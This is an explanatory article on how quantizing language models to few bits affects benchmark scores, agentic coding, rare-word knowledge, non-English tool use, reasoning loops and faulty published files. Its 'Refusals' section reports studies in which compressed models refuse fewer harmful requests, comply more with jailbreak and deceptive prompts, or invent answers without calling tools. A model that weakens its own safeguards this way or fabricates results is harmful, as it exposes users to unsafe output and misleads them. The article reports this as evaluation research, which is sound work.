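Unsloth calls top-1 agreement "accuracy", but 78.9% does not mean that the file answers 79% of questions correctly or keeps 79% of the model's ability. Unsloth also makes the files it rates, and recommends the 594 GB one as a good balance of size and quality. It is more cautious in its notes on Qwen3.8-27B, where it writes that top-1 agreement is "not really effective on gauging actual inference".

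A given drop in agreement does not correspond to a fixed drop in tasks solved. At an agreement rate of 78.9%, a compressed model's first choice would differ from the full-size model's at about 9,000 of the 43,000 tokens that a reasoning model like GLM-5.2 writes for a task. Most of these differences do no harm. Software normally picks each token at random according to its probability, so even the full-size model would write a different text on a second attempt and might do the job equally well. But one wrong token in a file path or command can cause an agent to make further mistakes, and the agreement rate gives that token the same weight as any other.

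Compressed files of similar size can differ greatly in quality. In Unsloth's comparison of Kimi K3 files, its own 711 GB version has a perplexity of 2.13 (lower is better), while a rival's 725 GB version has a perplexity of 96. The rival's 725 GB file, which is 2-bit, also does worse than its 619 GB 1-bit file, which scores 54.56. The 2-bit file is therefore probably faulty, so the comparison is stronger evidence that people publish broken files than it is about 2-bit compression in general.

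### Near 4 bits

Kurt compressed one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 13 of llama.cpp's presets and ran each version on the same five benchmarks. The table shows three of them, along with the average of all five. GSM8K contains multi-step school math problems, HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose a sensible ending for a short description, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions exactly. Bits per weight are calculated from the file sizes.

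| Preset | Bits per weight | GSM8K | HellaSwag | IFEval | Average of five | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 79.1 | 72.6 | 80.1 | 69.9 | 7.43 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.6 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 | 69.2 | 7.62 |
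| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 68.8 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 77.2 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 65.5 | 8.96 |

The "3-bit" presets average between 3.6 and 4.3 bits, so Kurt's results cover the range just above and just below 4. Down to 4.7 bits, the model loses almost nothing. At 3.6 bits, it loses 4 points on average and more than 9 on the mathematics problems, but its HellaSwag score barely changes. HellaSwag requires only one judgement, picking the most likely ending, while a mathematics problem requires every step to be right.

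Q5_0 and Q5_K_S have the same size and perplexity, but their GSM8K scores differ by 3.4 points. Kurt takes such gaps as a sign that the details of a format matter as much as its number of bits. Part of the gap may be chance, because GSM8K has only about 1,300 questions and a score near 77% has a standard error of more than one point. Chance may also help explain why Q5_0 beat the original, and Kurt also warns against taking that result at face value.

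All five benchmarks are short. Test results for coding agents near 4 bits are mostly good, but the studies are small, and the final score often stays about the same while the way the model works changes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss from 4-bit quantization in four coding models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It compared each model at 16 bits with two 4-bit versions, one made with AWQ and one with GPTQ, for eight comparisons in all. Each version attempted 115 competition programming problems in Python three times, for 345 attempts. In each attempt, the model could write a program, run it on the examples, read the result and revise, up to five times.

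That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the problems were very hard for these models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 48 of its 345 attempts at 16 bits, 37 with AWQ and 38 with GPTQ. Both are drops of more than a fifth, which would matter to a user. The AWQ drop was statistically significant on its own, but not after the team corrected for making eight comparisons. Scores fell in all six comparisons on the Qwen models and rose in both on the fourth model, Devstral.

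The clearest change was in how the smallest model reached its answers. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded on 17 attempts in one shot, without running its program first, and on 10 by testing and revising. With AWQ it succeeded on none in one shot and 25 by testing and revising. With GPTQ the numbers were 3 and 20. The total changed little (27, 25 and 23), so a user who looked only at the score would have missed this. The compressed model would probably have done much worse if it couldn't run and test its programs.

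Devstral changed in the other direction, making a valid tool call on 8.7% of attempts at 16 bits and on 1.2% with GPTQ. Its failures also shifted from programs that crashed to programs that ran but took too long or gave wrong answers, which are harder to notice than crashes.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested agents three times on each of ten tasks that required reproducing a known software bug. They compared 16-bit Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters to 8-bit or 4-bit versions of the same models. In five matched pairs, the compressed versions succeeded in 17, 19, 18, 15 and 21 of 30 runs, compared with 18, 18, 14, 14 and 21 for the originals.

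On the four hardest tasks, the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the 16-bit version in 4. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute two of the four extra successes to speed. The 8-bit version wrote about 41 tokens per second, compared with 23 for the 16-bit version. Each run was limited to two hours, and the 16-bit version reached that limit seven times. Compression can therefore raise a score under a time limit without making the model more capable.

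The same 8-bit model did worse on the six easier tasks, succeeding in 13 of 18 runs, compared with 17 for the original. On one task, the original set a time limit on many of its test commands, so it recovered when a program hung. The compressed model never set one, and two of its three runs ended when a command froze. The researchers suggest that quantization may disrupt careful habits like this before it disrupts reasoning. This is a guess based on two frozen runs, but it fits Mehboob and colleagues' results. It also fits a study by Jang and others, cited by García-Carrasco and colleagues, in which agents kept the same score at 16, 8 and 4 bits while one type of failure became up to 2.5 times as common.

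A newer model also did well in tests near 4 bits. Kim cites a blog post in which imec, a Belgian research centre, found that Nvidia's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B solved at least as many long programming tasks as the 16-bit original. In Nvidia's own test, the same version scored within 1.6 points of the original on Terminal-Bench.

The main exception is a study by Dong and colleagues, which tested 15 models on 12 kinds of agent task. It found that 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on what they call real-world applications. These include simulated science experiments, text adventure games and jobs that call on several tools. The models in that part of the study date from 2024 and early 2025 and had at most 8 billion parameters, and each kind of task had between 20 and 90 test cases. Small, older models probably have less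 capability to spare, though the study suggests that tasks combining many skills degrade first.

### Between 4 and 2 bits

The best evidence on lower bit counts comes from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which several makers have compressed. Unsloth has tested their files on long tasks, mainly with DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from 91 code repositories. According to Kim, a task takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. An agent solves a task only if all the tests pass, including those that passed before it started.

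On short tests, 3-bit files look almost perfect. A file that a laboratory at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria made with a method called GSQ-RCO scored 96.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. In Kim's version of the test, which allows eight tries at each of 60 problems, a gap of that size is four answers in 480. On DeepSWE, the same file solved 29 tasks, only about 63% of the roughly 46 that the original solved.

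The table lists every result Kim reports for compressed versions of this model. Each percentage compares a file with the 16-bit original in the same test set-up. EXL3, a format from an independent developer, uses trellis codes, as NariQ does.

| Bits per weight | Maker or method | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to BF16 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, relative to BF16 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
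| 4.16 | Unsloth | 90% | 94% | Unsloth |
| 3.80 | Unsloth | 93% | 96% | Unsloth |
| 3.77 | EXL3 | 77% | 93% | Unsloth |
| 3.50 | GSQ-RCO | 88% | 93% | Unsloth |
| 3.47 | Unsloth | 85% | 101% | Unsloth |
| 3.00 | GSQ-RCO | 63% | 87% | Unsloth |
| 3.00 | NariQ | 107% | 102% | Kim |
| 2.91 | EXL3 | 24% | 73% | Unsloth |
| 2.85 | Unsloth | 72% | 90% | Unsloth |
| 2.75 | GSQ-RCO | 61% | 72% | Unsloth |
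| 2.50 | Unsloth | 54% | 75% | Unsloth |
| 2.50 | GSQ-RCO | 42% | 64% | Unsloth |
| 2.50 | NariQ | 105% | 96% | Kim |
| 2.27 | Unsloth | 32% | 69% | Unsloth |
| 2.00 | NariQ | 75% | 84% | Kim |

In Unsloth's tests, files between 3.5 and 4.2 bits solved 77% to 93% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, while files at 3 bits and below solved 24% to 72% as many. Terminal-Bench scores fell much less. The 2.27-bit file solved 32% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original but scored 69% as high on Terminal-Bench.

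Long tasks probably suffer more because an agent has more chances to make a mistake it can't undo. If compression added a 0.3% risk of such a mistake at each tool call, the agent would lose 1.5% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when they took five calls, and 36% when they took 150, which is about what the 3-bit GSQ-RCO file lost. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't independent and agents repair many of them. But it explains how a defect too small to show up on a mathematics test can make an agent fail a long task.

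The number of bits explains only part of the differences. At about 2.9 bits, Unsloth's file solved three times as many tasks as the EXL3 file. EXL3 and NariQ use the same family of codes but finished at opposite ends of the table, so the code itself can't decide the outcome. This is consistent with Kim's argument that the choice of calibration data and the division of bits between modules matter more for agents.

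Unsloth's figures also show that a compressed model can solve most of the tasks the original would, up to a point, even when its output rarely matches the original's. Unsloth's 2.85-bit file reproduced the original's output over 32 tokens only about a quarter of the time, and the next smaller size did so less than 10% of the time. Later versions of those two files solved 72% and 54% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

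NariQ's own results look far better than the rest. Kim's files solved 47 tasks at 3.0 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2.0 bits, compared with 44 for the original model. There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers.

Kim tested only the original and the NariQ files, and took the results for rival files from Unsloth. Kim used the agent program Claude Code at its highest effort setting, with one attempt per task and a three-hour limit. Unsloth used a simpler program called mini-swe-agent and tried each task at least three times. Dividing by each set-up's own 16-bit score removes only part of the difference between the two set-ups, because compression may lower scores more with one agent program than with another. Kim also read Unsloth's scores off a chart, accurate to within about half a task.

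The 16-bit model's score varies with the test set-up. It solved 44 tasks for Kim and about 46 for Unsloth, and Qwen reports 42.2%, or nearly 48 tasks. That spread is wider than the gap between NariQ's best file and the original, so NariQ's apparent gains of 5% and 7% are best read as no measurable loss.

Each task was attempted once, so luck also has a large effect on the results. For an agent that solves about 39% of 113 tasks, the number solved would vary by roughly five from one run to the next. Kim therefore also compares the average share of new tests that pass on each task, which gives partial credit. On that score, the 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit files were 1.9 and 1.5 points ahead of the original, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.6. These results are compatible with a true loss of four or five points. On Terminal-Bench, the 2.5-bit file was 2.4 points behind the original, with a standard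 error of 3.2.

The loss at 2.0 bits is better established, because it appears in every long test. The 2.0-bit file trailed the original by 7.3 points on DeepSWE and 10.2 points on Terminal-Bench, and each gap was more than twice its standard error. Its score also fell from 97.7% to 86.0% on AIME, but only from 82.4% to 80.9% on RealWorldQA, which asks questions about photographs. As with Llama 3.1 8B, scores fell most on tasks that take many steps.

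Kim has an interest in NariQ's success, as Unsloth has in its own files, and each beat its competitors in its own table. Neither has run both sets of files in the same set-up, which would be the simplest check. Kim did publish the files and the software to run them, so others can do it. Until somebody does, NariQ's results show that a 27-billion-parameter model can probably keep nearly all its ability at 2.5 to 3 bits when whoever compresses it calibrates it on agent work. Models compressed in more ordinary ways lose a good deal more, and most of the downloadable files for larger models were made in those ways.

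### Below 2 bits

In its notes on version 3.0 of its quantization method, Unsloth warns about the smallest Qwen3.8-27B files under the heading "1-bit should not be used for agentic use-cases". Versions below 2.85 bits tend to repeat themselves, and the smallest may return an empty reply when reasoning is turned off. They may also fail to call tools, or keep calling them without stopping. Unsloth found that they still answer short factual questions, the sort of ability that multiple-choice benchmarks test.

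Larger models seem to tolerate heavy compression better. In November 2026, Unsloth reported that a "1-bit" version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 65.8% on DeepSWE and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A "1-bit" version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 54.0% and 68.3%. Both did better on DeepSWE than the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B, which solves about 40%, so some models can evidently still work as agents after heavy compression.

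These scores don't show how much the two models lost. Measuring that would require the score of each full-size model in the same set-up. Scores from elsewhere are a poor substitute, since three testers got three different results for one 16-bit model. The "1-bit" label also overstates the compression, as it does for Kimi K3. Unsloth keeps the lookup tables in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 4 bits or more, because the model reads entries from them at random and rounding the tables further damages the model. Unsloth reports that one version of the model is 79% smaller than the original and has about 80% top-1 agreement, close to that of Kimi K3's 594 GB file.

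Results from Qwen3.8-27B suggest that the 594 GB Kimi K3 may not work well as an agent. An earlier 9 GB Unsloth file of Qwen3.8-27B, at about 2.6 bits per weight, had a top-1 agreement of 82.5%, but a later and probably better file of nearly the same size solved only 54% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original model. One model with agreement near 80% can thus be a capable agent while another is badly weakened.

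Model size may help explain the difference. Dong and colleagues measured how much of the structure of a model's output survives 4-bit compression and thought that larger models might be more robust, but they compared only models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In Mehboob and colleagues' tests, however, the largest Qwen model had the largest drop. Neither study shows what happens at 2.8 trillion parameters, where the weights have already been compressed once to 4 bits.

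None of the studies described here tested a trillion-parameter model at 1 or 2 bits, and task scores from such models would show how much capability is lost. Unsloth rates its Kimi K3 files by prediction alone, without task scores. For Qwen3.8-2.4T, it offers files of 397 and 508 GB, which average about 1.3 and 1.7 bits per weight, and reports that benchmarks of the new formats in the smallest files are still running. Independent scores would be more useful, since Unsloth would again be testing its own files.

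The time testing takes probably explains much of the gap. Running DeepSWE's 113 tasks one after another, at 50 minutes each, takes about 94 hours. A home machine that generated text a tenth as fast would need more than five weeks, and the result would still be uncertain by about five tasks. Someone with a large server could finish much sooner by running many tasks at once, but they could also run the model at 4 bits, so they have little reason to care how well it works at 1.7 bits.

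## Losses that common benchmarks miss

A compressed model can keep its scores on general benchmarks and still refuse fewer harmful requests, lose the meanings of uncommon words, or repeat itself until it reaches its token limit. Most of the evidence on these losses comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which researchers can test on a single graphics card.

### Refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether a compressed model that still writes well also still refuses. It covers six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, each in several llama.cpp formats and most also in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions, for 51 combinations. Kadadekar measured quality by how coherent replies were and how closely they matched reference texts. The safety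 tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal), truthfulness and social bias.

In nine combinations, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate dropped by at least 10 points. Seven of these were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The table shows some of the nine.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
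|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Compression is unlikely to have improved Llama 3.2 1B by 8 points, so the quality measure is probably crude, and a harder benchmark might have shown quality losses in some of these files. The refusal results look more reliable. An AI model judged the replies, and when a second one rejudged 11,470 of them, the two agreed on 90% and all nine cases held up, but no human checked the labels.

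The llama.cpp formats did much better. At Q4_K_M and above, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in every model. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after the full set of safety checks.

AWQ and GPTQ do not always weaken refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B gave safe replies to 92.9% of a set of English jailbreak prompts at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ.

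Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so the drop did not reflect better judgement. In a test of how easily refusals give way, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of 562 requests, up from 18.0% before quantization. The third model showed no significant change.

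Kaya then added random errors to the weights, as large as the real rounding errors but in a different pattern. On average, these hardly changed the models' behaviour. The shifts therefore came from the particular errors in each file, and the number of bits does not predict the shifts. For Qwen2.5-3B, one format with 5.0 bits per weight raised harmful output by 4 points, while Q4_K_M, with the same number of bits, caused no shift. Text-prediction scores did not reveal the shifts either. With only half of the real rounding error applied, Llama predicted text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

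Even at 8 bits, where overall rates stayed the same, compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the overall rate has changed.

Quantization may affect milder kinds of misbehaviour more than blatant ones. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) evaluated Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from each of several tests. A plain 4-bit version followed instructions almost as well as the original (82.3% against 83.3%) but went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%. Compliance with more serious harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, which could be chance with 300 prompts.

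Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models of 13 or 70 billion parameters or to frontier systems. The same caution applies to Kimi K3. Unsloth's prediction-based ratings don't measure whether the 594 GB file refuses more or fewer requests than the original. A change in refusals may not matter to someone running the model alone, but it should matter to a company offering it to customers.

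### Rare words

The loss of rare knowledge is easy to miss because a model can still spell a word correctly and use it in a grammatical sentence. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested this with 429 rare English words and 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, each in a series of llama.cpp formats down to Q2_K where that version existed. For each word, each model wrote three sentences containing it and, separately, a one-sentence definition.

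When Granite 4.0 H 1B was quantized from 16 bits to Q2_K, the share of its outputs containing the requested word fell only from 91% to 89%, but the share of words it could define fell from 84% to 48%. For example, it could no longer define "dirge", a mournful song, yet still used the word, as in "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

In their most compressed standard versions, all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of their correct definitions. Fifteen models with 2.6 billion parameters or more lost at most 14%. Of the remaining four, one lost 43% and three produced almost nothing usable. In the less compressed Q4_K_M versions, none of the 24 models with at least a billion parameters showed a significant loss, but two of the three smaller ones did.

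Quantization damaged definitions of rare words more than those of common ones. One model with 1.2 billion parameters lost 49% of its rare-word definitions but only 8% of its definitions of 100 common words. Perplexity did not reliably predict these losses. At Q2_K, it rose by 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for Granite 1B, but Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%.

The study included two mixture-of-experts models, which have 7 and 8.3 billion parameters in total but use only about 1 to 1.5 billion for each token. One lost no definitions and the other lost 9%, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in total lost 30% to 67%. Stored parameters seem to protect rare knowledge even when few of them are active, which would help a model like Kimi K3. But two models are little evidence, the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and Q2_K keeps more bits per weight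 than Kimi K3's smallest files.

Being larger may not protect a model's other abilities from compression. Singh and colleagues cite a study of 50 compressed models by Hua and others, in which up to 21% of individual answers switched from biased to unbiased or the reverse, while the average score stayed the same. Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters were no more stable than those with half a billion.

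### Languages other than English

Singh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Marchisio and others in which compression lowered Japanese scores on automatic benchmarks by 1.7% on average, while people who read the models' replies to realistic prompts found a drop of 16.0%. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) reports that the same study found more damage in other languages than in English, and the most in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet.

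Prejzner tested whether three models built for Polish could still use tools after compression. Most of the 67 tasks were written in Polish, but the tools, which looked up and converted weather data, had English names and settings. Polish place names change their endings with the grammar of the sentence, so a model had to turn "Łodzi" back into "Łódź" before it could look up the city. The table gives the number of tasks each model solved.

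| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 54 | 36 | 48 | 3 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 30 | 34 | 31 | 10 |
| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 13 | 15 | 15 | 1 |

All three collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit presets, which average roughly 4 and 3 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B. In more than half of its failures at Q2_K, Bielik 11B answered without calling any tool, usually inventing a temperature or forecast.

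The study shows that a model's score at one precision is a poor guide to its score at the next. Bielik 11B solved fewer tasks at 4 bits than at 3, although that dip may be chance. The study does not show that quantization does more harm in Polish than in English. At 8 bits, the 7B model solved 8% of the long Polish tasks and 56% of the long English ones, but it did better in Polish on short tasks, and the 11B model showed no such pattern. The Polish and English tasks also differed in kind.

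*Offline AI Modules* (Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami, 2026) reports more encouraging results for three models of 2 to 5 billion parameters, which sorted 400 news articles in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba by topic. Quantizing the models to Q4_K_M did not significantly change their accuracy, although perplexity rose by up to 6.4% in some languages. But choosing a topic from a short list is much easier than writing good Yoruba, and the Japanese result suggests that readers would notice a loss in the writing.

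### Reasoning that never ends

Reasoning models write a marker to end their chain of reasoning before they answer, and a heavily compressed model may never write it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *RTAQ*, using three mixture-of-experts models of 30 to 80 billion parameters. They compressed the experts to about 2 bits per weight and left everything else at 16 bits. The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each attempt was limited to 100,000 tokens.

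| Version | Bits per expert weight | Problems solved | Finished reasoning | Ended in a loop | Solved, among finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 77.6% | 97.2% | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| GPTQ | 2.25 | 50.1% | 75.3% | 23.2% | 64.2% |
| GSQ | 2.13 | 66.4% | 84.0% | 14.0% | 77.0% |
| RTAQ | 2.02 | 70.2% | 90.1% | 9.4% | 77.1% |

When the GSQ and RTAQ versions finished their reasoning, they solved nearly as large a share of the problems as the original model. Much of the loss came from attempts that never reached an answer. The GPTQ version had also lost problem-solving ability. It scored 95.7% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, against the original's 96.8%, so a user who checked only short problems would have missed both the unfinished attempts and the weaker problem-solving.

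Choi and colleagues traced the failure to stop to 223 of the model's 10,240 experts, which the router picks in at least 80% of cases just before the reasoning ends. Standard measures of importance average over all tokens, so they mostly rank these experts near the middle, because the experts matter at very few tokens. When the researchers blocked them in the uncompressed model, it finished on 60% of science questions, down from 98%. Blocking other experts that the router used just as often had no effect. RTAQ therefore stores the 223 at 3 bits and divides the remaining bits among the others.

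Even with the 223 experts protected, the model finished only 37% of its programming attempts at 1.63 bits per expert weight, compared with 28% without protection. Kimi K3's 594 GB file averages 1.7 bits per weight. It may do much better, because Kimi K3 is 80 times the size of this model and was quantized with a different method, but looping is the first fault to look for. The problem also varies between models. In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, at most a tenth of attempts ran out of tokens with any method.

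On a home machine generating 6 tokens per second, a model that repeats itself for 100,000 tokens runs for more than four and a half hours without producing an answer. Cutting off the reasoning helps somewhat. When Choi and colleagues stopped the GPTQ version at the length the original had needed and made it answer, it solved 41% of the programming problems it had lost by failing to finish.

In very small models, the breakdown can also affect ordinary replies. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a plain 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B lost at most about 5 points on multiple-choice tests, but its score for writing short programs fell from 41% to 9%. On a set of harmful requests, 42% of its replies were highly repetitive, compared with 3% for the original model and about 8% for a version of similar size quantized with AWQ.

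### Faulty files

Some published files do not work. Singh and colleagues found three such files among the official downloads of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The 2-bit versions of Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-3B lost at least 97% of their ability on both the sentence test and the definition test. The Qwen file produced strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts, and its perplexity was 21,797, compared with 9 for the original. The download pages carried no warning. Singh and colleagues also cite a separate audit by Patodiya, in which five of 305 files in Ollama's library failed every test.

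It is unclear whether somebody made a mistake with these files or the models stop working when compressed that much. Researchers who make their own files have had the same problem. Kaya had to discard a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that a version of Gemma 7B made with another method, SmoothQuant, gave invalid replies to 99.8% of prompts.

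The two rival Kimi K3 files with perplexities of about 54 and 96 in Unsloth's comparison are probably faulty too. Their perplexities were 37 and 66 times the full-size model's, while the largest increase among files that still worked in Singh and colleagues' perplexity tests was about 2.6-fold.

Even working files of the same model at the same quantization level can differ in how much they lose. At Q2_K, Ollama's version of Llama 3.2 1B lost 61% of its rare-word definitions and Unsloth's lost 44%. A good review of one maker's file is weak evidence about another's.

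### Testing a compressed model

Comparing a compressed file with the full-size model takes an afternoon for short prompts and longer for agent work. Someone who cannot run the full-size model can test it through paid hosted access, preferably from the developer, since other hosts may serve a compressed version.

1. **Check that the file works.** Afariogun and colleagues use 20 fixed prompts, including greetings, simple questions and short instructions, in each language they support. A broken file usually fails at this stage. If the maker publishes a perplexity for the full-size model, llama.cpp can measure the compressed file on the same text.
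2. **Give both models the same prompts.** Use the same settings and instructions, and save every reply. Count the prompts that only the original got right and those that only the compressed model got right. In Kaya's test of Llama 3.2 3B, 67 of 400 verdicts changed, 54 in one direction and 13 in the other, which is far too lopsided for chance. If 10 of 100 verdicts change and split six to four, the test has found nothing.
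3. **Use real tasks.** Include the specialist terms the work depends on and ask for definitions, not just sentences. Include every language the model will have to write, and have a fluent speaker compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Anyone who wants an agent should test long tasks, with results that a program can check.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Prejzner ran Bielik 11B three times at 8 bits with ordinary random sampling, and it solved 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks. Running the full-size model twice shows how much its results vary without any compression.
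5. **Record how replies end.** Note each reply's length and whether it finished, and set a token limit so that a loop cannot run all night.
6. **Check refusals in both directions.** Use some requests that the model should turn down and some harmless ones that resemble them. Public test sets contain both kinds, and XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts for detecting needless refusals.

The results apply only to the file tested. A new download from the same maker, or the same model in a different format, needs at least the first two steps again.

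## Choosing between a compressed large model and a smaller one

A 2-bit file can hold about four times as many parameters as an 8-bit file of the same size, so the owner of a machine has to choose between a large model with coarsely rounded weights and a smaller one with nearly exact weights. The table shows the largest model that fits at each of three compression levels in the memory left after the KV cache and the software take their share.

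| Bits per weight | 32 GB graphics card (23 GB for weights) | 128 GB laptop (110 GB for weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 billion parameters | 440 billion parameters |
| 4.5 | 41 billion | 196 billion |
| 8.5 | 22 billion | 104 billion |

On both machines, the newest small models at 4 bits or more are currently the safer choice for most work. Large models at about 2 bits probably contain more factual knowledge. One of them has also done very well on long programming tasks, but it needs more than 128 GB of memory.

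### Setting the memory and speed limits

The owner should first decide how much text the model has to handle at once, because the KV cache and the weights share the card's memory. Migdał, in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, gives the model's cache as about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens, so the 98,000 tokens that Migdał reserved for a coding agent take about 7 GB. After that and a gigabyte or two of overhead, a 32 GB card has about 23 GB left for weights. Someone who asks only short questions could use 28 GB for weights.

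The next limit is speed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as usable if it writes at least 5 tokens per second. That speed is too slow for a model that reasons at length. Willison asked a 17 GB Qwen model to draw a pelican, which took 21 minutes with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the model wrote 3,715 tokens in 137 seconds, or 27 per second. At 5 tokens per second, the 21-minute answer would have taken nearly two hours.

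A mixture-of-experts model is much faster than a dense one when part of it must stay in ordinary memory. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista reports 35 to 40 tokens per second from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters, but only about 4.5 from the dense 27-billion-parameter one, and calls the dense model "borderline unusable" on that machine.

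The time a model takes to finish an answer is a better measure of speed than tokens per second, because some models generate far more tokens than others to reach the same answer. The investor Tunguz gave 25 short work tasks, such as summarising articles, to two local Qwen models. The mixture-of-experts model generated 113 tokens per second and the dense one 52, but the dense model finished sooner, in 7.2 seconds on average against 10.0, because it needed a third as many tokens. An AI judge rated their answers almost the same.

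Once both limits are fixed, the owner can list the models that fit and run them on the same real tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) recommends judging correctness, waiting time, memory use and the reliability of tool calls together. The tests described earlier for a compressed file work equally well for comparing two different models.

### Comparisons at equal memory

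Among models of the same generation, a larger one at 4 bits usually beats a smaller one at 8 or 16 bits. In the data engineering study, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 80.0% of tasks at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16. The 4-bit version needs about 6.5 GB and was faster and more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which needs about 8 GB. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) found the same with smaller reasoning models. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits beat a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, even though the smaller model could write nearly twice as many reasoning tokens. One exception is competition mathematics, where 8-bit and 16-bit weights made better use of memory than 4-bit ones.

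Research on quantization-aware training also supports choosing a larger model at lower precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fitted a formula for how a model's error depends on its size and precision, and the formula implies that a fixed amount of memory is better used for more parameters than for higher precision. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the best number of bits falls as the developer uses more computing power for training. These results may not apply to most files for home use, which are quantized after training.

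When the models come from different generations, the newer one often wins despite being smaller. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested short questions about patient records:

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 53.6 GB | 92.1% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 16 | 61.8 GB | 95.1% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 4 | 20.5 GB | 94.1% |

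The Qwen model is about a year newer. Even at 4 bits, it did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama while using well under half the memory.

None of these studies compared a large model at 2 bits with a small one at 4 to 8 bits, but the results for Qwen3.8-27B give a rough idea of how much better the large model would have to be. Unsloth's 2.5-bit file of that model solved 54% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, and its files near 4 bits solved about 90% as many. If a larger model lost the same share at 2.5 bits, its original version would have to solve about 1.7 times as many tasks as the small model's original version for the compressed large model to match the small one near 4 bits.

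On short questions, a much smaller lead would be enough. Migdał found no difference between the 2-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B on a test of following instructions, and the 2-bit version scored only slightly lower on graduate-level science questions.

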